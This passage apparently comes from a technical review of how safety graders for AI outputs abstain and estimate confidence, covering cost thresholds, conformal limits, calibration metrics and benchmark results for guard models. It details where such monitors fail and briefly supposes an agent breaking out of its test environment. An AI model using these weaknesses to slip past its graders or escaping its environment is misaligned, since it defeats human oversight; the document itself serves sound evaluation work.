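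An evaluator might care about the accuracy of the reported unsafe rate as well as total cost. The true rate is 2%, but the forced grader reports 6.7%. Abstention followed by imperfect review lowers the reported rate to 3.9%. If the verdicts will only be averaged into a score, abstention has helped a good deal more than a saving of 260 suggests.

### A test in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested cost-based abstention on content moderation. Nine language models judged whether posts and videos broke a platform's rules, and could answer that the evidence or the definition was inconclusive. A much simpler statistical model then estimated the chance that each label was right, using the language model's probabilities for its possible answers, its stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the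 system marked the case for human review. No one reviewed these cases in the study, and the cost calculation assumed that reviewers would always be right.

The researchers priced a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the customers the business would expect to lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. If both kinds of error cost the same, R/A + R/B is 1.28, which is above 1, so a grader choosing between two labels shouldn't abstain. If its label was probably wrong, it would do better to switch to the other. However, the system that Bachar and colleagues tested couldn't switch labels and could only trust a label or escalate it.

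The reported savings are large for text but mixed for video. On about 900 text examples, 150 of which GPT-4o mini had labelled wrongly, trusting every label cost $127. The best of the simpler confidence measures cost $132 and escalated 331 cases, while the new method cost $38 and escalated 148. On about 300 videos, the cost fell from $42 to $22 for GPT-4o mini but rose from $42 to $47 for Qwen3-32B.

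The cost formula seems to count every avoided error twice. It adds the full cost of an error when the system trusts a wrong label. When the system escalates a wrong label, the formula adds the cost of the review and subtracts the cost of the error. The subtraction would be fine if the formula measured savings relative to trusting every label, but then a trusted error should add nothing, since it would have happened anyway.

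The double count changes when escalation looks worthwhile. If a label has probability s of being right and an error costs 1, trusting the label has an expected cost of 1 − s. By standard accounting, escalating it costs 0.64, so the system should trust any label with s above 0.36. Under the formula, escalating costs 0.64 − (1 − s), so the system should trust a label only when s is above 0.68. Bachar and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest cost, so the double count would have affected that choice as well.

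The extra credit also affects the savings. The published accuracy scores and the number of escalations imply that the system caught 105 of GPT-4o mini's 150 errors on the text examples. An error cost about $0.85, so removing the extra credit raises the total cost from $38 to about $127, the same as trusting every label. (Recalculating the total from the stated ratio of 0.64 gives about $118, a saving of 7%.) The system is still cheaper than simpler methods, since the same correction raises the cost of the best of them from $132 to about $231. The paper's check of other cost ratios doesn't help, because it appears to mix dollar amounts with relative costs.

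So the method was good at finding errors, but reviews cost too much for escalating them to save much. If a review cost 0.025 times as much as an error, the ratio of review cost to false-pass cost in the running example, the same 148 escalations would have cut the total cost by about two thirds.

### When harm has no agreed price

Lost customers can be priced in money, but it's much harder to put a number on the harm of passing a response that helps someone make a weapon, so choosing A = 200 can look like false precision. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and rejections may not be measured in the same units. People who agree on all the facts could still choose very different values of A.

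How much a false pass matters also depends on what the verdicts are for. In an evaluation, a false pass makes a model look safer than it is, which harms people only indirectly, if it leads to a bad release decision. One false pass moves an average over 10,000 responses by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But if the grader is searching transcripts for an agent that broke out of its test environment, one false pass might hide the only transcript that shows the breakout.

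An evaluator can limit errors instead of weighing them against abstentions. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways to do this: set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as weighing does. The grader accepts verdicts whose expected loss is below a cutoff and abstains on those above it, choosing at random for ties where necessary. The approaches differ only in how they determine the cutoff.

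For a safety grader, the natural error rate to limit is the share of truly unsafe responses it passes. In the running example, this is 20 out of 200, or 10%. To meet a 5% limit, the grader would have to lower its pass threshold until at most 10 unsafe responses fell below it.

An evaluator who limits false passes also needs to limit false failures or assign them a weight, because otherwise a grader could meet the limit with 100% coverage by failing everything. Assigning a weight may be feasible, because false failures and reviews both mostly take up staff time. If reviewers are perfect, the upper threshold of 1 − R/B doesn't depend on A. Imperfect reviewers will pass some of the unsafe responses they see, so the threshold then depends on A as well.

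Singh and colleagues show how to build such a limit into a grader using conformal prediction. To apply this to safety verdicts, the evaluator would take a set of cases known to be unsafe and find the value of p that only about 10% of them fall below. The grader would treat "unsafe" as a possible label for any new case at or above that value. The evaluator would do the same with known safe cases to decide when "safe" is a possible label. If exactly one label is possible, the grader issues it, and if both or neither are possible, it abstains. Provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones, the grader will on average pass no more than 10% of unsafe cases, without anyone having to assign a number to harm.

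Cutoffs should be set separately for each label. Singh and colleagues compared shared and separate cutoffs on 15 datasets from fields such as credit scoring, fraud detection and medicine. With a shared cutoff, the labels kept as possible included the true one in an average of only 30.5% of rare-class cases. The figure was 92.2% with separate cutoffs. The common class largely determined the shared cutoff, so it could meet its overall target while excluding the true label in most rare cases. None of the datasets involved AI graders, but the problem comes from class imbalance, and unsafe responses are usually the rare class, so the same problem should arise in safety evaluations.

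Singh and colleagues' cost results are less convincing. They report an average cost of 0.021 per case for one version of their method, compared with 0.340 for a rule that never abstains. But that version abstained on 71.9% of cases, and the 0.021 seems to leave out the cost of reviewing them. At 0.5 per review, a price the study uses elsewhere, the reviews alone would average 0.36 per case. They also report that review can be worthwhile at a price of up to 4.35 when a missed case costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. At that price, failing every doubtful case would be cheaper, because it costs at most 1 per case.

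A limit on false passes still implies a cost for harm. Suppose that, to stay within the limit, a grader can pass only responses with p below 0.01. If a review costs 5 and reviewers are perfect, a team that set the cost of a false pass at 500 would use the same threshold. The advantage of a limit is that people can discuss and check it. An audit can test whether no more than 5% of unsafe responses pass without review, but not whether a false pass costs 500. The drawback is that a limit ignores the cost of meeting it, so a weak grader might have to send almost everything to review.

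Sometimes the number of reviewers is fixed. Singh and colleagues point out that the queue will grow without end if cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Suppose reviewers have time for only 500 of the 800 responses in the running example. They should start with the responses where review saves the most. If reviewers are perfect, those are the ones with p near 0.09, where each review saves about 13. A review at p = 0.5 saves only 5, the same as at p = 0.05, so sorting the queue by how close p is to 0.5 would put the wrong responses first.

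Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, propose limiting abstentions separately for each class. On one dataset, an earlier method with an overall limit of 10% abstained on 30% of the rare class and 8% of the common one, whereas separate limits kept both below 10%. Separate limits make the workload more predictable, but a safety team may not want them, because sending many unsafe responses to review is fine if reviewers catch them and the grader would otherwise have let them through.

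### Different costs for different harms

One set of costs is unlikely to suit every kind of harm. A response that uses mild profanity and one that explains how to culture a pathogen might break the same policy, but passing the second by mistake is far worse. The thresholds apply to one case at a time, so each category can have its own. With B = 20 and R = 5, the review band changes with the cost of a false pass like this:

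| Cost of a false pass (A) | Band with perfect reviewers | Band with imperfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.025 to 0.75 | 0.033 to 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 to 0.75 | 0.0033 to 0.064 |

As harm becomes more serious, the grader should pass fewer responses on its own. If reviewers miss 10% of unsafe cases, it should also fail more of them on its own. In the bottom row, a response with a 10% chance of being unsafe should fail without review, because the risk that a reviewer wrongly clears it outweighs the downside of a probable false failure.

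Better reviewers would change this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection in Chow's rule vary by case, so a category can have more expensive reviewers as well as more serious errors. Suppose a specialist charges 10 instead of 5 but makes each kind of mistake only 1% of the time. The band in the bottom row would then run from about 0.005 to 0.25. For the worst harms, the specialist would be worth the extra money on many responses that the grader would otherwise have failed without review.

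A response may also belong to several categories, or the grader may not know which one applies. The expected cost of passing it is then the sum of each possible harm's probability times its cost. A 1% chance of a harm that costs 2,000 adds 20, which is enough to justify a review that costs 5, even if the response is otherwise clearly fine.

Limits on false passes should also be set separately for each type of harm. If 8 of the 200 unsafe responses concern weapons, a grader could pass all 8 and still meet an overall limit of 5%, which allows 10 false passes. A separate limit for weapons would prevent that.

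Separate thresholds may be justified even when all errors are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal and a threshold for each class gives a better trade-off. But every extra threshold needs its own labelled cases. Singh and colleagues warn that cutoffs become unstable with fewer than about 50 examples of the rare class, and recommend smoothing the estimates or pooling similar groups. Eight known weapons responses would be far too few, and the most serious categories will often have the fewest examples.

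## Getting a confidence score from a grader

Cost-based thresholds need p, the probability that a response is unsafe, but a grader normally outputs only a verdict. Some methods estimate p directly, while others estimate confidence, the chance that the verdict is right. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, p equals the confidence in a fail, or 1 minus the confidence in a pass.

Evaluators have five common ways to get a score:

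| Score | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The grader's text | A few words, or one more call |
| Agreement over repeated runs | The grader's text, with random sampling | One full grading per extra run |
| Agreement among different graders | The text of several models | One full grading per extra grader |
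| Trained error predictor | Labelled verdicts, plus the grader's internal activations or written reasoning | Labelling and training, then very little |

### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express a given verdict, since "fail" and "FAIL" may be different tokens, and divides by the total for both verdicts:

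p = q(fail) / (q(fail) + q(pass))

If the fail tokens have a total probability of 0.54 and the pass tokens 0.36, p is 0.6. The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that express neither verdict, and the formula leaves it out.

That becomes a problem when the grader was about to write something other than a verdict. With 0.01 on "fail" and 0.02 on "pass", the formula still returns 0.33, which looks like a usable score. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied graders that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a choice from the first token anyway, it usually favoured whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed 89.7% of these choices, compared with 47.5% when the graders could write out their answers. An evaluator should therefore check the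 verdict tokens' total probability before trusting the ratio.

Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic offered none for Claude, and OpenAI offered them for GPT-5.4 only with reasoning switched off.

### Why reasoning makes the token probability uninformative

Many graders write out their reasoning before the verdict. If that reasoning already states that the response breaks a rule, "fail" is the only sensible verdict to write next. The probability of the verdict token therefore shows how well the verdict fits the reasoning, but not how easily the grader could have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict.

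Let r be a piece of reasoning that the grader might write about case x. The overall chance that it fails the case is

P(fail | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(fail | x, r),

where the sum runs over every possible r. The token probability gives only the last factor, for the one r that the grader happened to write. Suppose that 60% of the time the grader's reasoning leads to a fail and 40% of the time to a pass, each with near certainty. A single run will then show a token probability close to 1.0 for whichever verdict it reached, even though the grader is close to undecided.

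Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect by having GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9. Asking for a brief explanation first cut the average standard deviation of the score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write its analysis and verdict in a structured format, and more than 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. Xu found a median probability of 1.000 in a similar set-up.

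An evaluator could ask for the verdict before the reasoning. In 30 of 40 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, averaging over the possible scores was more accurate without an explanation. But their strongest model was GPT-4o and the task was to compare short responses, so a grader reading a long agent transcript probably still needs to reason first.

### Asking the grader how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the grader for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model the question and its own full answer, asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, and divides by 100. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the statistical software library MAPIE, instead asks for the probability that an answer contains unsupported claims, though the scores in the example are simulated. A safety grader could be asked for the probability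 that a response is unsafe, which gives p directly.

A grader's stated confidence is generated text and may not match how often the grader is right. Graders tend to state numbers that are too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is well calibrated.

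Token probabilities can make a stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses ten confidence levels, numbered 0 to 9, and averages over the probability P(d) that the model gives to each:

c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model puts 0.6 on level 9, 0.3 on level 8 and 0.1 on level 5, its confidence is 0.88, whereas level 9 alone would give 0.95. Another hybrid, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the "true" token as the confidence score.

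### Counting agreement

Repeated runs can capture uncertainty that a single token probability misses, because each run may reason differently. The evaluator grades the same case several times with random sampling and sets p to the share of runs that fail the case. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tried between 5 and 30 runs and settled on 10.

Ten runs give p only in steps of 0.1. That is too coarse for the running example, where the grader should pass a response only if p is below 0.025. Even if the share of failing runs matched p over many runs, a response with a p of 0.05 would pass all ten runs about 60% of the time and so skip the review it needs. Coarse scores also leave fewer distinct thresholds to choose from. In Xu's fact-checking panel, 99 confidence thresholds produced only 17 levels of coverage.

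The larger problem is that a grader can make the same mistake every time, such as misreading a rule, so that all ten runs agree on the wrong verdict. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which error detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such mistakes. This is expected, since these errors have the highest agreement.

Changing the case slightly between runs is a harder test. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), individual runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority choice 98.7% of the time on one benchmark, but the model reversed 36.7% of its choices when the two answers swapped places. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives six safety graders translations and paraphrases of the same exchange and finds inconsistencies in all of them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether a grader changes its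 verdict when challenged once or repeatedly. A verdict that changes after an irrelevant edit is a good candidate for review, but one that stays the same could still be wrong.

Different models might make different mistakes, so evaluators also use panels of graders and take the share that fail a case as p. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent evidence such a panel provides. If k graders make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

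k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent graders. If their errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and the panel is worth all k. If they always err together, φ is 1 and the panel is worth one. Nine models from seven developers had a φ of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth only about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

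When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict doesn't justify a confidence of 1.0. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which human annotators disagreed, and a clear safety rubric might give better results. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with ten open-weight graders, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

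### Training a model to predict errors

With enough labelled cases, an evaluator can train a second, much smaller model to predict whether the grader's verdict is right. Bachar and colleagues used a statistical model as this kind of error predictor for content moderation.

Radharapu and colleagues train a confidence predictor on the grader's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The predictor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the predicted confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The probe needs about a tenth of the computation of running the grader repeatedly, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally don't give.

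Qi and colleagues estimate confidence using only what the grader writes. They measure what share of its reasoning steps support the final verdict, how one-sided its findings on individual claims are, and how much of its quoted text appears in the source. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, combines these measures with simpler features such as the number of hedging words. A grader that listed three violations and then passed the response would score low on the first measure, even if its "pass" token had a probability of 0.9999.

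Any error predictor has to learn from labelled mistakes, and the most important ones may be scarce. The forced grader in the running example makes 20 false passes in 10,000 responses, so a random labelled sample of 1,000 would contain about two. A predictor may also work poorly on new material. Radharapu and colleagues found that their probes were too cautious on an easier benchmark.

### Calibration and error ranking

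Confidence scores can be useful because they are well calibrated, meaning they match how often the grader is right, or because they rank errors well, meaning wrong verdicts get lower scores than right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

Here are ten invented verdicts, seven of them right, with two confidence scores:

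| Verdict | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 8 | No | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 9 | No | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 10 | No | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.70 are right, but it can't be used to tell which three are wrong. Score B is far too high, but every wrong verdict has a lower score than every right one.

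The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting verdicts into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. Score A has an ECE of 0. With bins 0.1 wide, all of score B's values fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.946 and the accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.246.

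ECE can be low even when a grader's confidence in a rare verdict is far too high. Suppose the forced grader in the running example gave its 9,330 passes a confidence of 0.998, which is about right, and its 670 fails a confidence of 0.60. Only 27% of those fails are correct, so their confidence is 33 percentage points too high. But fails are only 6.7% of all verdicts, so the overall ECE would be about 0.02. Evaluators should therefore calculate ECE separately for passes and fails.

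AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures error ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: someone picks one right and one wrong verdict at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with each tie counting as half a win. The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of right and wrong verdicts. With score B, the bet wins on every pair, so the AUROC is 1. With score A, it ties on every pair, so the AUROC is 0.5. If verdict 7 had been wrong and verdict 8 right, the bet would have won on 20 of the 21 pairs with score B, for an AUROC of about 0.95.

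Even when a confidence score has an AUROC well above 0.5, using it to decide when to abstain can discard many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports a simulation in which a score with an AUROC of 0.71 could reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding 52% of the correct answers.

The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. With score B, selective risk is 0 up to a coverage of 70%, then rises to 12.5% at 80%, 22.2% at 90% and 30% at full coverage. Averaging the risk over the ten steps gives an area under the curve (AURC) of about 0.065, where lower is better. With score A, any threshold accepts either everything or nothing. If the evaluator broke the ties at random, the expected risk would be 30% at every coverage, giving an AURC of 0.30.

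*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, the one whose confidence score has the better ROC curve throughout also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout, and vice versa. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to compare scores for the same grader. AUROC does not measure how often a grader is wrong, so comparing different graders also requires the risk-coverage curve.

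*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. With ten verdicts, an error ranked first adds 0.29 to AURC, while one ranked last adds only 0.01. The paper proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases rather than by accepted cases, which changes these contributions to 0.10 and 0.01. A safety team might want a heavy penalty for confident errors, but much of AURC's penalty comes from very low coverage, where the team would never run its grader. The team would do better to look at the curve near the coverage it plans to use.

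### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is generally too high or too low. It first converts p into a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. It then divides z by a positive number T, the temperature, and converts the result back:

p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that an evaluator who has only the probabilities can get the same result by computing p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

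Guo and colleagues choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a labelled set. For score B, that T is about 2.6. It lowers the highest confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 and the lowest from 0.91 to 0.71, which halves the ECE to about 0.12 and leaves the AUROC at 1.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. In a binary task, this doesn't change the order of the cases by confidence, and a p above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so the verdicts and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that better abstention needs scores that reorder the cases, and that rescaling alone does little.

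With three labels, changing the temperature T can change which response has the higher top probability. Suppose a grader assigns "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one response, and 0.55, 0.45 and 0 for another. The first response has the higher top probability, but at T = 2 its top probability falls to 0.46 and the second's falls to 0.53.

A single temperature also can't correct a grader that leans towards one verdict. Only 27% of the fail verdicts in the running example are right, but temperature scaling can't lower the confidence of a fail verdict below 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, replaces z/T with az + b, and the extra term b can shift every case towards "safe". This shift may change some verdicts and how the verdicts rank by confidence, but the order of the cases by p stays the same as long as a is positive.

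*Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) suggests fitting T only to cases on the side of 0.5 where the decision threshold is likely to be. For a grader with a pass threshold of 0.025, those are the cases with p below 0.5. But if the labelled set is small, this subset may contain no errors. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting T in that case is 0, which would make the grader completely certain of everything. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

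### Which measure matters for which decision

If reviewers have time to check only three of the ten invented verdicts, only error ranking matters. With score B, they would check all three wrong verdicts, while with score A they would have to pick at random and would find 0.9 of them on average. Score B's numbers are too high, but that doesn't change which verdicts the reviewers check.

Calibration matters when the threshold comes from costs. Suppose an error costs 1 and a review by a perfect reviewer costs 0.2. Under Chow's rule, the grader then issues only verdicts with a confidence above 0.8. With score B, it would issue all ten verdicts, at a cost of 3. With score A, it would send all ten to review, at a cost of 2. With score B after temperature scaling, it would issue two verdicts and send eight to review, at a cost of 1.6. Applying a threshold of 0.925 to the original score B would have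 the lowest cost, 0.6, because only the three wrong verdicts would go to review. An evaluator needs labelled cases to find such a threshold, because the scores alone don't show which verdicts are wrong.

Even when review time is fixed, ranking verdicts by confidence is not enough to decide which to review if false passes are worse than false fails, because reviewing a pass is then more useful than reviewing a fail with the same confidence. The evaluator can put passes and fails in separate queues and start each with the least confident verdict, but dividing the reviewers' time between the queues still requires calibrated probabilities.

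## How well confidence tracks error in tests

Tests against trusted labels show that graders are usually too confident. Their confidence can still help an evaluator find wrong verdicts, though how much varies widely between models. The most detailed evidence comes from Hu (2026), which uses *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that combines seven existing safety datasets. Their contents include harmful responses, jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), toxic comments and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each dataset supplies about 200 items, half of them harmful.

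Hu gave every item to six general-purpose models and asked each model to decide whether to flag it and to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability of the token for the chosen option and, in a separate analysis, the agreement across five runs. Four dedicated guard models graded most of the same items. The general-purpose models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and old, all dating from 2024 or earlier. Only one of the datasets consists entirely of prompts paired with responses, and none contains long agent transcripts.

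The labels come from the original datasets. As a check, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, and measured their agreement with the labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis dataset, so some of the verdicts counted as errors there may be defensible.

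### Overconfidence and how far scaling corrects it

All six general models were overconfident. The table shows their expected calibration error:

| Model | Token probability | Token probability after temperature scaling | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
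| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

Temperature scaling cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The corrections were large, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. At Qwen2.5-7B's temperature of 8.1, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.70.

Stated confidence was better calibrated than the raw token probability for all six models, but after scaling, the token probability was better calibrated for five of them. An evaluator who has token probabilities and some labelled cases therefore has little reason to prefer stated confidence.

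These results probably overstate how well temperature scaling works. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of datasets. A temperature fitted on one dataset might do much worse on another. The probabilities also depend on the even split between harmful and harmless items. If a grader correctly gives an item a 90% chance of being harmful in such a test, a similar item would have only about a 16% chance in the running example, where 2% of responses are unsafe.

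### How many errors abstention catches

Hu then ranked the items by token probability and withheld the verdicts with the lowest confidence. The last column follows from Hu's error rates:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate with the least confident 20% withheld | Error rate with the least confident 50% withheld | Share of all errors in the withheld half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
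| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Confidence helped every model, since withholding half the items at random would catch only 50% of the errors. But a team that used OLMo-2-7B and sent half its cases to reviewers would still get wrong verdicts on about a quarter of the rest.

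Calibration error would not have warned the team. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have almost the same calibration error, 0.127 and 0.126, yet confidence is far better at finding the errors of Qwen2.5-32B. (Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B results as only indicative, because that model ran once and at mixed numerical precision.)

The error rates also combine false passes with false failures. OLMo-2-7B passed 54% of harmful items and failed 10% of harmless ones, so most of its errors were false passes. Even if all its false failures were in the accepted half, they would make up less than half of the errors there, so at least 15% of all the harmful items must have passed without review.

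Token probability ranked errors best for all six models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.048 with token probability, 0.067 with stated confidence and 0.115 with agreement over five runs. Agreement did worst for five of the models, probably because five runs give only three possible scores (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2).

### Good calibration on harmful items alone

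Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones, with an average confidence of roughly 90% on both. Its confidence therefore matched its accuracy on harmful items but far exceeded it on harmless ones, where it was right only 15% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B's flags were right only about 52% of the time on the balanced items, but a test made up only of harmful prompts would have made the model look excellent. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite problem, with a calibration error of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

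Even the direction of a model's errors could depend on details of the prompt. Hu's prompt used the letter A for flagging an item and B for not flagging it. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the letters, the model missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

### Dedicated guards

Early tests of guard models found poor calibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error of any guard was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Error also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Its error on responses ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which model had written them.

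The four guards in Safety-Flag did better than the general models on average, but not in every respect. The comparison leaves out the moral judgments, which are outside what the guards were built to detect:

| Grader | False failures (share of harmless items) | False passes (share of harmful items) | Calibration error | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
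| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |

The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlap with the benchmarks of the same names, which may have improved their results on those benchmarks. Without the overlapping pairings of guard and benchmark, the guards' calibration error averaged 0.13.

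ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, passed half of the harmful items. Its confidence was also worse at distinguishing errors from correct verdicts than the average general model's. This may be because a guard can be confident that a response follows its own policy even when the evaluator's rubric forbids that response. Evaluators should check that the guard's policy matches their rubric before relying on its confidence.

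A newer design may improve calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The guard chooses the label that makes the text easier to reconstruct, and the size of the difference determines its confidence. Across seven safety benchmarks that supplied none of its training data, its calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Its error was also lower than is typical of the 2024 guards, although the benchmarks differ and the developers were testing their own model. Better calibration also doesn't establish that the new guard is better at giving its wrong verdicts lower confidence than its correct ones.

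### When a whole dataset is graded badly

Confidence can pick out the worst verdicts in each dataset without revealing that one dataset is graded much worse than another. Here are two invented batches of 100 verdicts:

| | Errors among 80 verdicts with confidence 0.95 | Errors among 20 verdicts with confidence 0.70 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 92% |
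| Batch 2 | 24 | 14 | 0.90 | 62% |

In both batches, the less confident verdicts are wrong more often, so abstaining on them lowers the error rate. But the 80 accepted verdicts have an error rate of 2.5% in batch 1 and 30% in batch 2, and the confidence scores don't distinguish the two batches. This could happen if batch 2 came from a model whose style the grader misreads. The misreading would affect most of the batch, while confidence would still vary with smaller differences between cases.

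In Safety-Flag, OLMo-2-7B appears to have been more confident on the dataset it graded less accurately. It was wrong on about half of the BeaverTails items and 31% of the Aegis items. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 94% on BeaverTails and 73% on Aegis.

When Hu ranked all of OLMo-2-7B's verdicts together and withheld the least confident half, the error rate on the rest was 24.7%. Ranking them separately within each dataset lowered it to 19.3%. The pooled ranking probably kept too many confident but wrong verdicts on BeaverTails. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods gave similar error rates, 4.4% and 4.9%.

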